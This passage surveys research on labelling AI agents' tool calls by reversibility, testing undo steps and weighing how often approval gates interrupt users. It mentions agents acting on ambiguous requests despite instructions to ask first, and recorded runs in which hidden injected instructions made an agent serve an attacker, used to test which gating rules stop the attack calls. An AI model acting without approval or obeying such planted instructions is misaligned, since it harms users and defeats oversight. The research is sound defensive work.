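Later work changed parts of the method. *Learning to Undo* (2025) argues that a fixed time window misses ways back that take longer than the window, and that a single threshold is too coarse for all situations. It replaces the network's prediction with an estimate that the agent updates as it acts, and adds an explicit rollback procedure. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a classifier to check whether the agent's current state is irreversible, as part of a method for deciding when to ask for human help.

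### Labels for tool calls

An agent based on a language model usually acts through tools, which are functions for reading a file, sending a message or changing a database. Its designers know the list of tools in advance, so they can label each one as reversible or irreversible before the agent starts. The agent then doesn't have to learn that deletion is permanent by wiping real databases, which nobody would allow.

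In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five classes, which they have applied to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The examples below come from Git, a program that records successive versions of files, and SQLite, a database.

| Class | What recovery requires | Example call | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
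| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing | Show the changes waiting for the next Git version | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state by itself | Record a new version in Git | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A further step gives an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Create a database table | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
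| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clear the list of changes waiting for the next Git version | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would be enough | Run a query that changes a database | Never act without approval |

A call belongs in R1 only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent already has permission to restore that state, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A log may meet the first condition without meeting the others. Sending content to outsiders is always R4, even if the sender can delete the message, because deleting it doesn't make anybody forget it.

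A tool's label is based on the worst the tool can do, unless a rule can tell from the details of a call that it is safer. Such rules have to be narrow. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes something. A tool without a label counts as R4.

MCP already lets toolmakers attach hints about whether a tool only reads, is destructive or affects the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into classes for the 481 tools that had comparable ones. The classes matched their own labels for 363 tools (75 per cent), but most of those tools were read-only. Among the 178 tools that their registry places in R1 to R4, only 83 matched. None of the 13 compensable tools matched, because there is no hint for an action that can be made good at a price.

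Neither set of labels is known to be right. One of the researchers also reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had suggested. His ratings matched the registry's for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for six.

| Class in the registry | Tools rated | Same class in the review |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
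| R4 | 34 | 30 |

The two sets of ratings mostly match for calls that do nothing and calls that nobody can undo, but they differ for almost everything in between, where a graded scale was supposed to improve on a yes or no. The differences often came from unstated assumptions, such as who would carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might have noticed the change.

### Testing the undo button

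Waghmare and Sufi then tried some of the recoveries their labels assume. They chose cases likely to expose problems, so the results don't show how often recovery fails in general. The table compares cases where nobody else touched the data with cases where a colleague did some work before the agent tried to undo its own work.

| Agent's action and attempted recovery | Nobody else has made changes | A colleague has made changes since |
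|---|---|---|
| Edit a file, then restore a saved copy | The original returns | The colleague's edit disappears |
| Record a Git version, then step back one version | The original returns, unless a merge was in progress | The colleague's version is removed and the agent's remains |
| Create a table, then delete it | The original returns, except that automatic numbering leaves an empty internal table | The colleague's new row disappears |
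| Change a database row, then write back the old value if the row still holds the agent's value | The original value returns | The colleague's work survives, but the agent's change can't be undone if they changed the same row |

In the third case, deleting the table makes the database identical to the one the agent started with. Under the reachability definition, this is a perfect recovery, even though it destroys somebody's work. When other people are active, the agent should aim for the state that would exist if it had never acted, which was also the purpose of the inaction baseline. For files, a three-way merge achieved this when the two edits were in different paragraphs, but when they were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

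The last row also shows that an R4 label can depend on what the agent does beforehand. A database change is permanent once the database has accepted it, unless the agent saved the old value first. Waghmare and Sufi therefore allow a lower class if the system confirms, before the call, that it has saved a copy of everything the call will affect. If saving fails, the original class applies.

The same call can have different effects in different programs. When a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box was closed, reopening the tab recovered the text in Chromium and Firefox, but not in the version of Safari tested. All three browsers lost text in a richer editor. No single label for "close tab" is right in all these cases, so an agent has to check what the page has saved before relying on recovery.

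### Other scales for the same actions

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes, based on how databases handle long transactions. They use the classes to decide what the agent should do when its user changes the request halfway through. An idempotent action, such as reading a file, changes nothing. A reversible action has an exact inverse. For example, deleting a new file undoes creating it. A compensable action has no inverse, but a further action, such as paying a fee to cancel a ticket, can make the result acceptable. An irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of some data, has no adequate remedy.

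Suppose an agent is organising an event. It looks up venues, drafts a programme, books a room for 50 people and emails the speakers. The user then says that 80 people are coming. The booking is the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, so the agent goes back to just before it. It keeps the list of venues and the programme, cancels the room and sends the speakers a correction. In 1,008 test runs, this rule gave results about as good as starting over, with 14.6 times fewer wasted steps.

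The tools in these tests were simulated and already had class labels, so the result doesn't show that an agent could classify real tools. Zhai and colleagues stress that a better planner can't remove the consequences of an action already taken. A designer can reduce them by giving tools a cancel function or by moving irreversible steps to the end of the task. Moving those steps to the end gives the user time to revise the request, just as waiting gave the owner time to learn about the valley.

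*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) replaces classes with a score between 0 and 1. Before the agent changes anything, the program searches a hand-written list of which tools undo which others and assembles a possible sequence of steps to undo the change. Each step gets a score.

| How the step recovers the earlier state | Score |
|---|---|
| An exact inverse | w |
| An exact inverse that works only under some condition | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
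| Compensation that loses something | w × (1 − loss) |
| None, because the action uses something up for good | 0 |
| None, because the action has an effect outside the system | 0 |

Here w is the confidence of the person who wrote the entry, and the loss might be a cancellation fee. A sequence gets the lowest score among its steps, and the program blocks any call that scores below 0.80.

This number combines confidence in a recovery step with the share of value the step restores, which an agent might want to keep apart. An exact inverse with a confidence of 0.75 scores 0.75, and so does a compensating action that is certain to work but loses a quarter of the value. In the first case somebody should check the entry, and in the second somebody should decide whether the loss is acceptable. Scoring a sequence by its weakest step also ignores the number of steps. If ten steps each had an independent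 90 per cent chance of working, the whole recovery would succeed only 35 per cent of the time, but the sequence would still score 0.9 and pass.

The three systems disagree most clearly about a sent email. Zhai and colleagues class it as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class an email to an outsider as R4. Kang and colleagues give every effect outside the system a score of 0. A correction is enough for a wrong meeting time, but not for a leaked medical record. The class depends on what the message contains and who reads it, so an agent can't determine it from the tool's name alone.

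### Too many questions

A gate that stops risky calls is useful partly because models don't reliably stop themselves. In the office tasks described earlier, they often acted on ambiguous requests despite instructions to ask first. But each approval request interrupts someone, and there would probably be many, since 115 of the registry's 203 tools that change anything are in R4.

Waghmare and Sufi estimated the burden by applying several rules to 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some runs contained hidden instructions meant to make the agent serve an attacker. In 29 runs where the attack succeeded, the researchers could identify the call responsible. Their own rule adds a guard to the five classes. Once the agent has read any data, the guard raises a call to R4 if it could send data to an unapproved destination.

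| Rule for asking | Requests in 1,209 ordinary runs | Attack calls stopped for approval, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before calls of high severity | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask according to whether the call reads or writes | 1,895 | 18 |
| Five classes with the guard | 1,904 | 29 |
| The same, with saved copies of private files | 1,903 | 29 |

The classes with the guard caught 11 more attack calls than the rule based on reading and writing, with almost the same number of requests. All 11 were caught because the classes treat a visit to a web page as a possible data leak. If a visit counts as ordinary reading, both methods catch 18. The finer distinctions between degrees of reversibility therefore added little in these runs.

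Saving copies also barely reduced the number of interruptions. It removed just one request from the ordinary runs, because few of the calls involved private files that the system could save and restore. With the guard, the agent would have asked about 1.6 times per ordinary run, and only 119 of the 770 ordinary runs that had succeeded would have finished without a request. These figures come from old recordings, so they don't show what users would have answered or what the agent would have done after a refusal.

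Blocking calls outright has a different drawback, since it can make an agent worse at its tasks. Kang and colleagues tested their gate on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, using six models. On the airline tasks, the average reward of the four weaker models rose by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two stronger ones did worse. On the shop tasks, five of the six did worse, and one model's reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. The gate may help weak models mainly because many of the calls it blocks were mistakes. Reward also doesn't measure how much harm the gate prevented, so the gate could still be worth using where reward fell.

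Wrong labels can make these problems worse, by adding pointless requests when they are too high or letting a permanent change through when they are too low. Waghmare and Sufi report that their program gave the expected class in all 738 checks of its rules, but the expected classes came from those same rules. During the review, an AI system suggested R0 for a browser search tool because it had overlooked an option that names an output file.

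Even a correct label doesn't measure harm, so Waghmare and Sufi say their classes don't replace limits based on severity or permission.

A rough calculation shows how these considerations fit together. Asking is worthwhile if

p × r × L > c,

where p is the probability that the action is a mistake, r is the probability that the user notices the mistake when asked, L is the total loss if it goes ahead and c is the cost of the interruption. Being able to undo an action lowers L, but L still includes the harm done before anybody notices and the work of putting things right.

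Suppose an action has a 2 per cent chance of being a mistake (p), the user would catch 50 per cent of mistakes if asked (r), and asking takes half a minute of the user's time (c). If an agent moved a company's files into the wrong folders, it could put them all back, but the staff would still lose 200 minutes. Asking first saves 2 minutes on average, which is more than the half minute it takes. A mistaken thank-you email can't be taken back, but it would waste only 5 minutes, so asking saves just 3 seconds on average and isn't worthwhile. A gate based only on reversibility would let the agent move the files without asking but make it ask about the email. If the user gets so many requests that they approve them almost automatically, r might fall to 10 per cent. Asking about the files would then save only 24 seconds on average, which is less than the time it takes.
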